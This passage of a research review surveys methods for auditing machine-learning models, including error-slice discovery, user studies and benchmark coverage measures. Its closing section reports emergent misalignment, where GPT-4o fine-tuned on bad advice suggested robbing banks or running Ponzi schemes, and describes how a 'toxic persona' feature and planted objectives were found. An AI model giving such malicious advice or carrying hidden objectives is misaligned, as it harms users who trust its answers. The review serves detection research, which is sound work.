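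The best method, GH-ESD, scored 0.73 without using a map. It uses a language model to generate conditions under which a detector might fail, and a vision-language model to rate how well each object fits each condition. It keeps a condition if errors become more common as the fit improves. Conditions based only on the language model's general knowledge scored 0.62, and those drawn from descriptions of the images scored 0.21. General knowledge of what might go wrong was therefore much more useful in this test than looking for patterns in the data, although combining the two worked best.

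Plumb and colleagues also looked for natural faults by inspecting PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map for classes in which earlier researchers had reported weaknesses. Many of the weaknesses were visible, but in shapes that clustering algorithms handle badly. Frisbees without people or dogs appeared as scattered outliers. Ties without people formed several clusters, one of which was cats wearing ties. For baseball gloves, the model's confidence fell gradually towards the pictures taken away from a baseball field, with no clear border. One reported weakness, on tiger cats not shown in close-up, didn't appear on the map.

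Natural faults can also be much milder than planted ones. Earlier work had suggested that a classifier recognised tench, a kind of fish, by the hands of the person holding it. The map indicated that the classifier handled tench in nets well but had trouble with tench underwater. The researchers checked this with 40 new web pictures of each kind, and the classifier was right on all 40 of the held fish, 39 of those in nets and 35 of those underwater. SpotCheck's planted faults lowered accuracy from about 99% to almost zero. A drop from 40 to 35 is far harder to detect, and with so few pictures it could still be chance.

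In most of these cases the researchers knew what they were looking for. To test the map without that knowledge, they asked a colleague to pick an ImageNet class, and the colleague chose "library". The map showed low confidence for pictures of library exteriors, even when a sign identified the building, and for pictures of a single bookshelf. The low confidence for bookshelves may be due to the labels and not the model, since ImageNet also has a "bookcase" class.

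## User studies of what people conclude from clusters

When an algorithm returns a group of images, the developer's next step depends on how someone interprets the group. A developer who concludes that a detector misses stop signs in snow might collect winter photographs or delay the release in cold regions. If the conclusion is wrong, that effort or delay is wasted and the real fault stays in the model.

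### Fifteen readers and 60 groups of photographs

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people describe such groups correctly. They trained a model to detect objects in COCO photographs, without planting any faults, and chose aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli for the study. For each object, they took the top four groups from Domino, which searches CLIP embeddings, and the top four from PlaneSpot, which searches a two-dimensional map of the model's own activations. As a baseline, they made four more groups by sampling the model's errors at random.

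The readers were 15 computer science students with some training or practical experience in machine learning. Each read 12 of the 60 groups, so every group had three readers. For each group they saw 20 photographs, with a red border around those in which the model had missed the object. They described one kind of photograph on which they thought the model did badly, and ticked the photographs that matched. They did not know which method had produced the group.

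This gave 180 descriptions to check. For each one, the researchers used CLIP to rank the test photographs of the object by similarity to the description, looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched. They found at least 15 matches, the minimum they required, for 136 descriptions. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison sample, the 100 photographs that CLIP ranked closest to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". They used this sample rather than all photographs of the object because CLIP tends to favour clear, easy views. The model detected 88% of the broccoli in the sample, but only 58% across all the broccoli photographs.

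The researchers tried two other checks. One compared the matching photographs with all photographs of the object. The other did the same, but ranked photographs by how much better they fitted the description than they fitted the plain phrase.

| Source of the groups | Correct, main check | Correct, compared with all photographs | Correct, alternative ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
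| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |

Domino was significantly better than random errors in all three checks, while PlaneSpot was not significantly better in any. The methods ranked in the same order each time, but the share of correct Domino descriptions ranged from 53% to 89% depending on how the researchers gathered and compared the photographs. The study is therefore better evidence that Domino helps than of how often people describe its groups correctly. The photographs for the checks came from the test set that the methods had searched. If they included any from the original groups, the descriptions would look more accurate than they are, and Domino might benefit most because it and the check both rely on CLIP.

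PlaneSpot had found more of the planted faults on COCO than Domino had, so a method's benchmark score may be a poor guide to how well people understand its output. One possible reason is that CLIP learned from captions, so it may group images by things people have words for.

Readers found the algorithms' groups easier to describe than random errors, ticking on average about 13 of the 20 photographs as matching, compared with about 9. But descriptions that fitted more of the group were no more likely to be correct. The rank correlation between the number of ticks and the size of the accuracy gap was 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of the algorithms' groups.

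The three readers of a group often disagreed. They all wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' 40 groups, one of which was broccoli on pizza, and all three descriptions differed for 30%. These figures may understate the disagreement, since two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two judges thought so. Some groups probably contained more than one pattern. In a pilot study, readers could write whatever they liked and often named two kinds of photograph, such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes next to a striped animal.

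The study has several limits. Johnson and colleagues note that people who know a field well, such as clinicians, might read groups from that field differently. The 180 descriptions came from only 15 people, but the reported standard errors of 7 to 8 percentage points were calculated as if every description were independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The researchers also told readers that each group was meant to correspond to a real weakness and included no model without such weaknesses, so the results don't show how often people would see a fault in a sound model. Readers saw a fixed set of 20 photographs rather than a map they could explore. Several asked to see more, and one wanted to retrieve other photographs to test a description.

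### How a coherent group can mislead

Readers can describe a group correctly and still be wrong about the model, because these methods are designed to find errors. Suppose a test set has 2,000 photographs of giraffes and the model detects 83% of them. In 300 of the photographs the giraffe is behind a fence, and the model detects 270 of these, or 90%. A method that groups images by both appearance and error may put the 30 misses together and leave out the 270 detections. A reader who sees only the 30 misses may conclude that the model is worse at detecting giraffes behind fences, although it detects them more often than giraffes overall.

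The reader then sees 20 photographs, all with fences and red borders, and concludes that the model can't detect giraffes behind fences. The description fits the whole group, but in a random sample of 40 photographs with fences, the model would detect about 36 of the giraffes. Its accuracy on these photographs is 7 percentage points above its average for giraffes, so a developer who collected more pictures of fences would be working on something the model already does well.

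The distortion is smaller when a method only favours errors. Let $e$ be the true error rate on some kind of image, and suppose the method is $w$ times as likely to put an error in the group as a success. The error rate that the reader sees is then about

$$\frac{w\,e}{w\,e + (1 - e)}$$

If the true error rate is 10%, the reader sees an error rate of 50% when $w$ is 9 and 80% when $w$ is 36. The reader can't discover this difference by ticking the photographs that match a description, because the missing evidence is in the photographs outside the group.

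Searching one half of the data and measuring error rates in the other protects against chance findings, but it doesn't necessarily solve this problem. If the method uses the model's errors to sort the second half too, it will pick out the failed fence photographs again. To avoid this, the auditor has to choose photographs from the second half using only the description.

Johnson and colleagues suggest this mechanism to explain why coherence did not predict correctness, though they did not test it separately. Some of their participants may simply have picked the wrong feature. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example of the mechanism. One of Domino's groups had the caption "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", which describes a coherent kind of picture. When the researchers gathered new pictures that matched the caption,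 the classifier failed on only 10% of them.

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) repeats the objection and proposes collecting every example that fits a description, whether or not the model fails on it. Coherence is still a common goal, however. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task as finding groups with a high error rate that are as coherent as possible, so they are easier to interpret. Coherence is a sensible aim for readability, but the user study gives no reason to think a readable group is more likely to be a fault.

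A coherent group can also draw attention to the wrong cue. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applied spectral relevance analysis, the heatmap clustering that had found the padding on aeroplane photographs, to medical images from different hospitals. The known misleading cue was a colour cast, but the clustering instead separated a few images from one hospital that had a black bar across them. In photographs of faces, where the known cue was gender, it often grouped people by background colour. The bar and the background both appeared to be linked to the labels, so they may also have been misleading cues, but a reader who stopped there would have missed the known ones.

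### What other user studies measured

Most other studies of people using maps to examine models record what the participants did and how they liked the tool, but don't check their conclusions. *DendroMap* (2022) is an exception. It gave 20 students two views of the same model's activations: a t-SNE map with the images arranged in a grid, and a treemap, which shows clusters as nested rectangles that the user can open. Each student did seven tasks with each view.

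The students took about as long with the t-SNE grid as with the treemap, and all of them found the specific images they had to look for. When asked for large groups on which the model did well, they chose groups with an average accuracy of 92.2% using the grid and 93.2% using the treemap, a difference that wasn't significant. The task closest to an audit was to find a wrongly labelled image among the model's errors. The researchers judged 12 of the 20 answers reasonable with the grid and 15 with the treemap. The students' ratings favoured the treemap more clearly, with 6.0 out of 7 for discovering new insights, compared with 5.25 for the grid. No task involved finding a group on which the model failed and explaining why.

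*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of six experts who develop driver assistance and autonomous driving systems. They explored maps of the mistakes made by four object detectors and read explanations written by language models. On the map for the person detector, one expert noticed a dense patch that the clustering had not reported. It contained photographs of people with horses, and the expert saved it as a new group. A map can therefore help a reader find a group that the algorithm missed.

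The same study also shows how easily a tool's design can skew the evidence towards errors. An expert wondered whether snow affected the car detector, searched the map for cars in snow and kept 13 mistakes. The tool reported a precision of 0.38 (the share of its detections that were real cars) and a recall of 0.27 (the share of real cars it detected), which implies that it counted only three correct detections. The search covered only mistakes, and the tool added correct detections only if they were very close to one of those mistakes in the embedding space, so it may have left out many snowy photographs in which the model found the car. The expert's conclusion that snow and low visibility could affect performance is plausible, but this evidence couldn't establish it.

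Yan and colleagues then trained the person detector for one more round on images resembling eight of the groups the experts had saved. Its average precision, a combined measure of precision and recall, rose from about 75% to 79%, while another round on the original data lowered it to 73%. The experts had apparently picked out useful images, but this does not show that they understood why the model failed on them.

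In *VibE* (2025), six engineers at a large technology company used a CLIP map coloured by model performance. Two of them examined the same model, which generates views of an object from new angles, and explained its poor results differently. One blamed plant pots with holes, while the other, who knew the model better, blamed input photographs taken from unfavourable angles, such as a toy car seen from below.

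The first engineer tested the idea by searching for such pots. The 22 results had a higher average error than the dataset as a whole, and seven of them were in the cluster that had prompted the idea. Without those seven, the cluster was no longer significantly worse than average. But the engineer chose this description because it matched the cluster's worst examples, and removing the worst examples lowers the average error whatever caused the errors. The 15 pots outside the cluster would have been a better test.

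In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) gave five PhD students a dashboard of features from a language model that classifies news articles. The sparse autoencoder had 6,144 features, and the dashboard could rank them by how often the model was wrong on the articles that activated them. The students explored it for 30 minutes and gave it an average usability score of 79 out of 100, which counts as "good", but nobody scored the conclusions they drew. They liked the rankings but found some features impossible to interpret. The dashboard showed only a few words around each activation, so they often couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake or the article had the wrong label.

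Some evaluations are even less useful to an auditor. Participants in *ASAP* (2026) used a map to look for patterns in AI-generated images that a detector had misclassified. All of them completed both tasks, but completion only required giving the requested labels and explanations, whether or not they were correct. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that all four participants preferred the new tool to its predecessor on every criterion. In *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025), the eight students' accuracy differed substantially between two evaluation tools, but a corrected calculation indicated that the study needed more participants.

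### Letting a model name the groups

Since people are slow and disagree, developers increasingly ask a model to describe the groups. Gao and colleagues tested captions for Domino's groups in six ImageNet categories, such as bananas and brooms. They compared templates filled in by the language model BERT with captions from OFA, an image-captioning model. They found that 61.6% of the BERT captions and 33.3% of the OFA captions were nonsense or didn't mention the category. One caption was "a photo of setup by banana", and another described a group of lemons as three oranges and an apple.

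For each remaining caption, the researchers collected up to 50 matching images from a large web collection and measured how often two classifiers, ViT-H/14 and ResNet-50, failed on them. ViT-H/14 was much more accurate.

| Images | Failures, ViT-H/14 | Failures, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching BERT captions | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Matching OFA captions | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| Matching only the category name | 1.3% | 15.7% |
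| ImageNet validation set | 11.5% | 23.7% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the captions' failure rates are close to the baselines. That is true of the ImageNet figures, but those images come from another source and the researchers counted failures on them differently. For ViT-H/14, the captions led to several times as many failures as web images chosen by category name alone. The captions therefore carried some information about where the model was weak, though far less than an auditor would want from a list of supposed faults.

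A caption can also omit the relevant attribute even when the group is correct. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023), which proposes a rival method, reports that Domino found some of the correct groups in a dataset of faces where failures were related to race, but none of its descriptions mentioned race. Other descriptions included things that were not in the images, such as mammoths.

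Newer language models write more fluent labels, which can make mistakes harder to notice. For one group in *VISLIX*, a language model wrote that the detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog. The detector had more likely found only part of the dog, or a towel covered some of it. Most of the explanations for individual images were sound, and the error seems to have come from combining them into a summary. For another group, the language model listed fabric, spheres and wigs as objects mistaken for chairs, but the actual problem was that the detections were tiny. Giving the language model their relative size didn't reliably help.

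*VibE* describes a milder case, in which an engineer was examining a model that reconstructs photographs of faces. GPT-4o described the cluster with the worst results as people wearing headscarves and glasses, but most of the pictures showed the same woman giving speeches at different events. Although the label omitted this, it led the engineer to search the whole dataset for headscarves and hats, and separately for glasses, and the model did do worse on both.

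*VibE* also ranks possible causes of error automatically. GPT-4o lists ten differences between captions of ten of a cluster's worst images and ten of its best, and CLIP measures how well each difference separates the two sets of images. With ten differences scored on the same 20 images they came from, one may score well by chance, so the scores can't replace the engineer's search.

Labels for dictionary features can be wrong because a feature's strongest activations are often clearer than its weaker ones. In the news classifier, Kerrigan and colleagues found a feature whose strongest examples concerned nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones concerned international conflict in general. Another feature activated most strongly on the Space Shuttle, but also weakly on the word "shuttled" used in a sense unrelated to space. The dashboard calculates a feature's error rate from every article that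 activates it, however weakly, so a person or language model that names the feature from its strongest examples may attach the error rate to the wrong topic. The researchers propose giving strong activations more weight in the rankings, which would make the error rate better match the label.

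## Studies of coverage gaps in test sets and benchmarks

Slice discovery and the user studies both start with existing data. If a test set contains no night-time photographs, its map has no cluster for them and no sign that one is missing, so an auditor has to compare the test set with something broader to find the gap.

An auditor can look for gaps in a test set by comparing it with the training data. If the training photographs include night scenes and the test photographs don't, a map of both can reveal the difference, but it can't reveal a kind of input that is missing from both. A second dataset from another source may contain some of those missing inputs. For a language model, the auditor can also search a feature dictionary for features that no test question activates.

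The most relevant comparison is with the model's expected use, but nobody has a complete dataset of that use. Developers of automated vehicles call expected use the operational design domain, which covers the roads, weather, times of day and traffic in which a system should work. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation. Practitioners who took part in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of how several companies test such vehicles, reported no established method for deciding when they had covered enough scenarios.

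The reference used to measure coverage can also have gaps. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures from earlier work on driving. The first estimates how much of the operational design domain a set of recorded scenarios covers. The second estimates how much of the driving data fits a catalogue of scenario types, and if many recordings fit no type, the catalogue is incomplete.

Some coverage gaps are visible without a map. *Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* (2025), a review, found that developers of these models favour brain cancer datasets out of proportion to how common brain cancer is relative to other brain diseases. Comparing a list of datasets with a table of disease rates is enough to find this gap.

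### Neuron coverage

Software testers often measure what share of a program's code their tests run. *DeepXplore* (2017) adapted the idea to neural networks by counting neurons instead of lines of code. For a test set $T$ and a network with $N$ neurons, neuron coverage is

$$\mathrm{NC}(T,t) = \frac{\#\{n : \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}}{N}$$

Here $\mathrm{out}(n,x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 within its layer, and the tester chooses the threshold $t$. Suppose one input gives six neurons outputs of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. Coverage is then 67% (4/6) with a threshold of 0 and 17% (1/6) with a threshold of 0.75.

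Coverage also depends heavily on the network. In *DeepXplore*, the same 10,000 test images of handwritten digits covered 57.7% of the neurons in one network, 76.4% in another and 83.6% in a third. Yet *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved close to 100% coverage, and reports that testers can still find unusual failures after reaching 100%. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that a test set is complete.

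In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested whether raising coverage improves a test set. They took two standard algorithms for making adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong, and added a term that rewards alterations for activating more neurons. This produced 2,095 test sets for eight networks. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the share of successful attacks in only 2 of 64 combinations of network, algorithm and threshold, and the correlation was negative in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural.

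In another experiment, researchers took 30 images of each digit, all of which a network classified correctly, and altered them to raise coverage. Coverage rose by about 40%, to 0.34, but the network's answers became much less varied, and 45% of them were now "8". Images of an 8 activate many neurons, so the algorithm could raise coverage by making other digits look like an 8 to the network.

This experiment is stronger evidence against neuron coverage than the correlations with attack success. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that covering the input space and exposing faults are different goals. A test set of only edge cases might expose many faults but leave most ordinary inputs untested. Confusing the two goals also affected earlier evidence for coverage measures. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks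 Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the search for adversarial examples.

Neuron coverage also doesn't account for combinations of active neurons. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine a driving network in which one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single photograph containing both would activate both neurons, so both would count as covered even if nobody had tested a stop sign on an empty road. When a neuron stays inactive throughout the tests, the measure doesn't show what kind of input would activate it, so a tester doesn't know what to collect.

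A more recent measure, Neural Coverage, accounts for how neurons vary together. It averages the absolute covariances between the neurons in each layer, then sums these averages across layers. Kim and colleagues show that adding tests can lower this score. For example, if two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

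The measure's designers avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. If the tester runs the ±5 inputs first, the score goes from 25 to 62.5, because each pair raises it. In the opposite order it stays at 100. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the order changed the score by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

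### Comparing datasets in an embedding space

Another approach looks at how varied the test inputs are according to a different network. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, passed test images through VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. If each row of the matrix $V$ holds the features of one image, the geometric diversity of the set $S$ is

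$$G(S) = \det(V V^{\top})$$

This is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two images whose feature vectors have length 1 and an angle $\theta$ between them, it equals $1 - \cos^2\theta$. Identical images score 0, images at an angle of 30° score 0.25, and images at right angles score 1.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that, across four datasets and five networks, more diverse test sets tended to expose more faults, while neuron coverage and its successors were correlated with neither faults nor diversity. The researchers counted each cluster of misclassified images as one fault. Both this count and the diversity score depend on image features, so part of the association between diversity and faults may come from how the researchers measured them.

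Geometric diversity can help a tester choose between two test sets without running the audited model. But it compares images only with others in the same set, so it can't identify a gap. A varied collection of daytime photographs could score higher than a repetitive collection that includes some night scenes.

In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) compared 2,050 scenes from the driving simulator CARLA with an outside reference of 17,000 scenes that test vehicles recorded in six American cities. They turned each scene into a graph whose points are road users and whose links record who is following, beside or facing whom. Then they searched the graphs for 18 traffic patterns they had defined by hand.

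| Pattern | Real scenes | Simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle following another | 31.8% | 42.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at an intersection | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Cut-out at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |

In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane. A system tested only on these simulated scenes would encounter almost no cut-outs at intersections. The simulation also underrepresented certain combinations of maneuvers. For example, following and overtaking occurred together in 15.2% of the real scenes but only 1.8% of the simulated ones.

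The researchers looked for gaps in speed as well. They divided speeds into narrow ranges and counted a range $R$ as a gap if

$$p_{\text{real}}(R) \ge 0.005 \quad\text{and}\quad p_{\text{sim}}(R) < 0.15\, p_{\text{real}}(R)$$

where $p$ is the density of each dataset in that range. The first condition leaves out speeds that are rare on real roads, and the second requires a large shortfall in the simulation. For example, the simulated data had too few vehicles travelling at 12 to 15 metres per second in the lane beside a car that was following another.

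All of these findings came from patterns and measurements that the researchers chose in advance. To avoid defining every pattern, they also trained a network to give each graph an embedding of 192 numbers. The network learned to place two slightly altered copies of the same scene close together and different scenes further apart. An auditor could then look for regions with many real scenes and few simulated ones.

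Mühlenstädt and Bause say that the gaps they found by hand can be used as known answers to test the embedding. They display the embeddings with PCA and t-SNE and show pairs of neighbouring scenes, but they don't measure how many of the known gaps the embedding reveals. Measuring this would be useful, particularly because such plots can create or hide separation between datasets. The embedding also can't reveal gaps in weather or lighting, such as missing snow scenes, because the graphs record only the type, speed, position and movement of road users.

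An embedding of a medical image can leave out a lot of information. In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied five large pretrained image models that each produce one embedding, or list of numbers, for the whole X-ray and one for each patch. They added tiny dots, lines or blurred spots to half of the images and tested whether a simple classifier could use the embeddings to tell altered images from clean ones.

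With the whole-image lists, the classifier did little better than guessing, with an AUC between 0.500 and 0.524. With lists from only the patches that contained the change, the AUC was close to 1. The models had detected the change but lost it when they combined the patches. The problem was milder for real lesions. Among lesions of the same type, the AUC with whole-image lists was up to 0.243 lower for small lesions than for large ones.

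The results of Muthyala and colleagues suggest how a coverage map could fail, although they did not build one. If a hospital's patients include people with tiny lung nodules and the test set doesn't, a map of whole-image embeddings may place X-rays with nodules in the same region as X-rays without them, and the test set would appear to cover the hospital's patients. Mapping individual patches could avoid this, but each X-ray has many patches and a nodule may occupy only one or two of them. In the experiments, the researchers already knew which patches to examine.

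### Concepts that language benchmarks leave out

The most developed approach for language models is Competency Gaps, which Bohacek and colleagues used to find 314 concepts missing from ten benchmarks. It measures coverage against a feature dictionary, so an auditor can get a list of named concepts that the test questions don't activate. Neuron coverage and geometric diversity can't provide such a list.

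The method first measures how active each concept is in each question. If question $i$ has tokens $x_{i,1}, x_{i,2}, \dots$ and $a_c(x_{i,j})$ is the activation of concept $c$ on one of them, the score is the average over the question's $|x_i|$ tokens:

$$s_{c,i} = \frac{1}{|x_i|} \sum_j a_c(x_{i,j})$$

Averaging prevents long questions from counting more than short ones. The coverage of concept $c$ in benchmark $b$ is then its total score divided by the total for an average concept, where $K$ is the number of concepts in the dictionary:

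$$\chi_{\text{bench}}^{(b,c)} = \frac{\sum_{i \in b} s_{c,i}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c'} \sum_{i \in b} s_{c',i}}$$

If a concept's scores add up to 0.8 and the average concept's add up to 1.6, its coverage is 0.5. Its overall coverage is the average across all benchmarks, including those where its coverage is zero. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept "missing" if this average is below $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007, so a missing concept may still be slightly active in a few questions.

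The method also estimates how well the model does on each concept. Let $m_i$ be the model's mark on question $i$, from 0 to 1. The performance on a concept is the average mark, weighted by how active the concept is:

$$\chi_{\text{model}}^{(b,c)} = \frac{\sum_{i \in b} m_i\, s_{c,i}}{\sum_{i \in b} s_{c,i}}$$

Suppose two questions activate a concept. The model answers one correctly, where the concept's score is 0.2, and the other incorrectly, where the score is 0.6. Its performance on the concept is $(1 \times 0.2 + 0 \times 0.6)/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25$, although it answered half the questions correctly. Its overall performance on the concept is the average across the benchmarks in which the concept is active.

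The ten benchmarks cover mathematics, reasoning, factual accuracy and social bias. Every benchmark except Vectara, a test of factual accuracy, lacked at least 30% of the concepts in the Llama 3.1 8B dictionary. Far fewer concepts were missing from all ten, because some benchmarks contain concepts that others lack. Coverage was also very uneven. The best-covered concepts included English Premier League football and the start of a new conversation, while the worst-covered included keeping professional boundaries in roleplay and referring to the user's messages. The concepts missing entirely included explaining why the assistant needs more information and explaining the assistant's limitations.

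This suggests that the benchmarks rarely test how a model refuses requests or talks about itself, but the measurement may exaggerate the gap. The formulas use only the question's tokens, and a feature for an assistant explaining its limitations would probably be more active in an answer. A separate analysis of Chatbot Arena, where people compare the responses of two models, included the responses too. Rejecting inappropriate requests was still among the worst-covered concepts, which makes the finding more credible.

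The best evidence for the method comes from gaps that people can check without the dictionary. In SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software projects, compilation and computer security were among the least covered concepts. None of its twelve projects is a compiler or a security tool. In MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the researchers looked for pairs of concepts that rarely occurred together. These included "Cuba" with "invasions or military conflict", and historical events with the Middle East. A keyword search and a manual review found no questions about the Cuban Missile Crisis or the Arab Spring.

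These are real gaps, and a history teacher might have noticed the second pair of topics only after reading thousands of questions. But the researchers report only individual successes, so the share of proposed gaps that such a check would confirm is unknown.

### How far to trust the list of gaps

A gap in a benchmark matters only if the benchmark should have covered the concept. Bohacek and colleagues asked a language model to judge which concepts were relevant to each benchmark. The share of the Llama dictionary judged relevant ranged from 4.9% for WinoGrande, a narrow reasoning test, to 34.5% for Vectara. WinoGrande could therefore lack 30% of the dictionary without missing a relevant concept. The share of relevant concepts that a benchmark lacks would be more informative, and other researchers can calculate it because the relevance labels are public. However, those labels depend on another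 model's judgement of short descriptions, some of which may be wrong.

The performance scores require more caution than the coverage scores. Politely rejecting inappropriate requests was among Llama's lowest-scoring concepts, but that score was Llama's accuracy on benchmark questions that activated the feature for this concept. It doesn't measure how well Llama refuses requests, which would have to be tested with requests it should refuse.

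Hard questions can also make a harmless concept look like a weakness. Suppose a model gets 90% of school arithmetic problems right and 40% of competition problems. If only the competition problems require a boxed answer, the concept "boxed answers" will score about 0.4, even if boxing has no effect on accuracy. One of the worst concepts for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was "boxed numerical answers in a mathematical context". Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work. An auditor could reduce it by comparing the model only with other models on the same questions.

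The method can also return too many weaknesses to investigate. It flagged more than 8,000 concepts for Llama and more than 10,000 for Gemma 2 2B, out of about 16,000 in Gemma's dictionary. Rare concepts may account for some of these, since a concept active in only one question scores zero if the model answers that question wrongly. The researchers also compared the method's results with those of two behavioural testing tools, garak and AutoDetect, but agreement with another tool doesn't show that thousands of further findings are real.

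The concept "Foreign languages, names" had a low score for Qwen3-4B, so they wrote a logic problem about two people and ran it ten times with the people unnamed and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model answered correctly 80% of the time without names and 30% with them. This is the right kind of follow-up, but it used only one problem, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. They also didn't try names such as John and Peter, so the model might have had trouble with names in general.

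The scores changed little when the researchers removed questions. Across 100 repeats of the analysis, each leaving out a random 20% of the questions, the standard deviation was 0.014 for performance and 0.025 for coverage. Removing the questions most closely tied to the best-performing concepts lowered median performance by 0.6%, and removing those tied to the worst-performing concepts raised it by 1.3%. The results therefore don't depend on a few questions, but these checks can't show whether the concepts have the right names or whether the gaps matter, because a mislabelled feature would give equally stable scores.

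In a harder test, Bohacek and colleagues changed the dictionary, analysing Llama's results with the dictionary and activations of Gemma 2 2B. They report that the scores had a similar distribution and some of the same themes appeared, but the individual concepts often differed. For example, "Explaining time requirements and duration" had a low performance score with Llama's dictionary, and its nearest match in Gemma's was "Dates and numeric sequences".

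For the DeepSeek model, the list of missing concepts included "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry", although two of the ten benchmarks consist entirely of mathematics problems. The label could be wrong, or other features in the dictionary might represent the mathematics in those problems. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that larger dictionaries may learn narrower, combined concepts as well as concepts that smaller dictionaries lack. A larger dictionary can therefore divide a well-tested subject into many features, some of which no question activates. Because the number of missing concepts depends on the dictionary as well as the benchmark, an auditor should search the questions for a concept before reporting it as a gap.

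A dictionary can also lack a subject altogether, and then the method can't detect that a benchmark lacks it too. Bohacek and colleagues prefer the audited model's own features to a separate text embedding because they want the gaps to reflect what that model represents. That makes sense for explaining the model's mistakes. But whether a benchmark contains questions about a particular law doesn't depend on the model, so an auditor looking for missing subjects could also use a larger model's dictionary or a list written by people who know the field.

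## Feature maps of language models with planted objectives

Auditors can also use a feature dictionary to look for faults in a language model itself. If a developer had secretly trained a model to promote a dessert brand, a dictionary of the model's activations might contain a feature for the promotion, but it would also contain tens of thousands of others, for subjects such as grammar, geography and cooking. Nobody can study them all, and a sinister label is little evidence that a model is faulty. One feature in the dictionary of Wu and Che is active on requests to write phishing emails or spread rumours, but a model has to recognise such requests to refuse them.

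Auditors therefore look for features that are unusual in the model they are examining. They can compare it with its own earlier version, with one other model or with a group of models.

### Before and after training

Betley and colleagues found that training OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training a model on 6,000 examples of bad advice about a single subject, such as health, law or personal finance. A copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

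The researchers measured misalignment with 44 questions that might elicit it, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, they ran these questions through the model before and after the bad training. They read both sets of activations with the same dictionary of 2.1 million features. For each feature $i$, they calculated the change in its average score:

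$$\Delta_i = \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

They kept the 1,000 features that had increased most and tested each by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. They looked for features that made the original GPT-4o misaligned when added and made the badly trained copies behave better when subtracted. This left ten features with especially strong effects.

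The most powerful of these features ranked tenth by increase. It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several other features concerned sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. GPT-4o had apparently learned from ordinary text to imitate such characters, and training on bad advice made it imitate them more often. The change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the subjects tested.

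The feature also gave an early warning. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, it was substantially more active, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. In the mixtures the researchers tried, misaligned answers first appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But the researchers knew which of the 2.1 million features to watch because they had already studied models with this fault.

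Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy audit, since the misbehaviour was known, easy to reproduce and came from brief, narrow training. They also ranked the features using only the text of the training examples, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, and someone reading those 100 labels might well have become suspicious. They would still have had to find out what each feature does, and the steering test measured only a kind of misbehaviour the researchers already knew about.

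*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses the same comparison and keeps the 200 features that increased most for each subject. The researchers then select from these by hand, prioritizing features with labels about jailbreaks, harmful content, manipulation or sarcasm. This manual selection suits a search for a known kind of fault, but it would probably exclude features for unrelated behaviors, such as praising desserts.

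### One dictionary for two models

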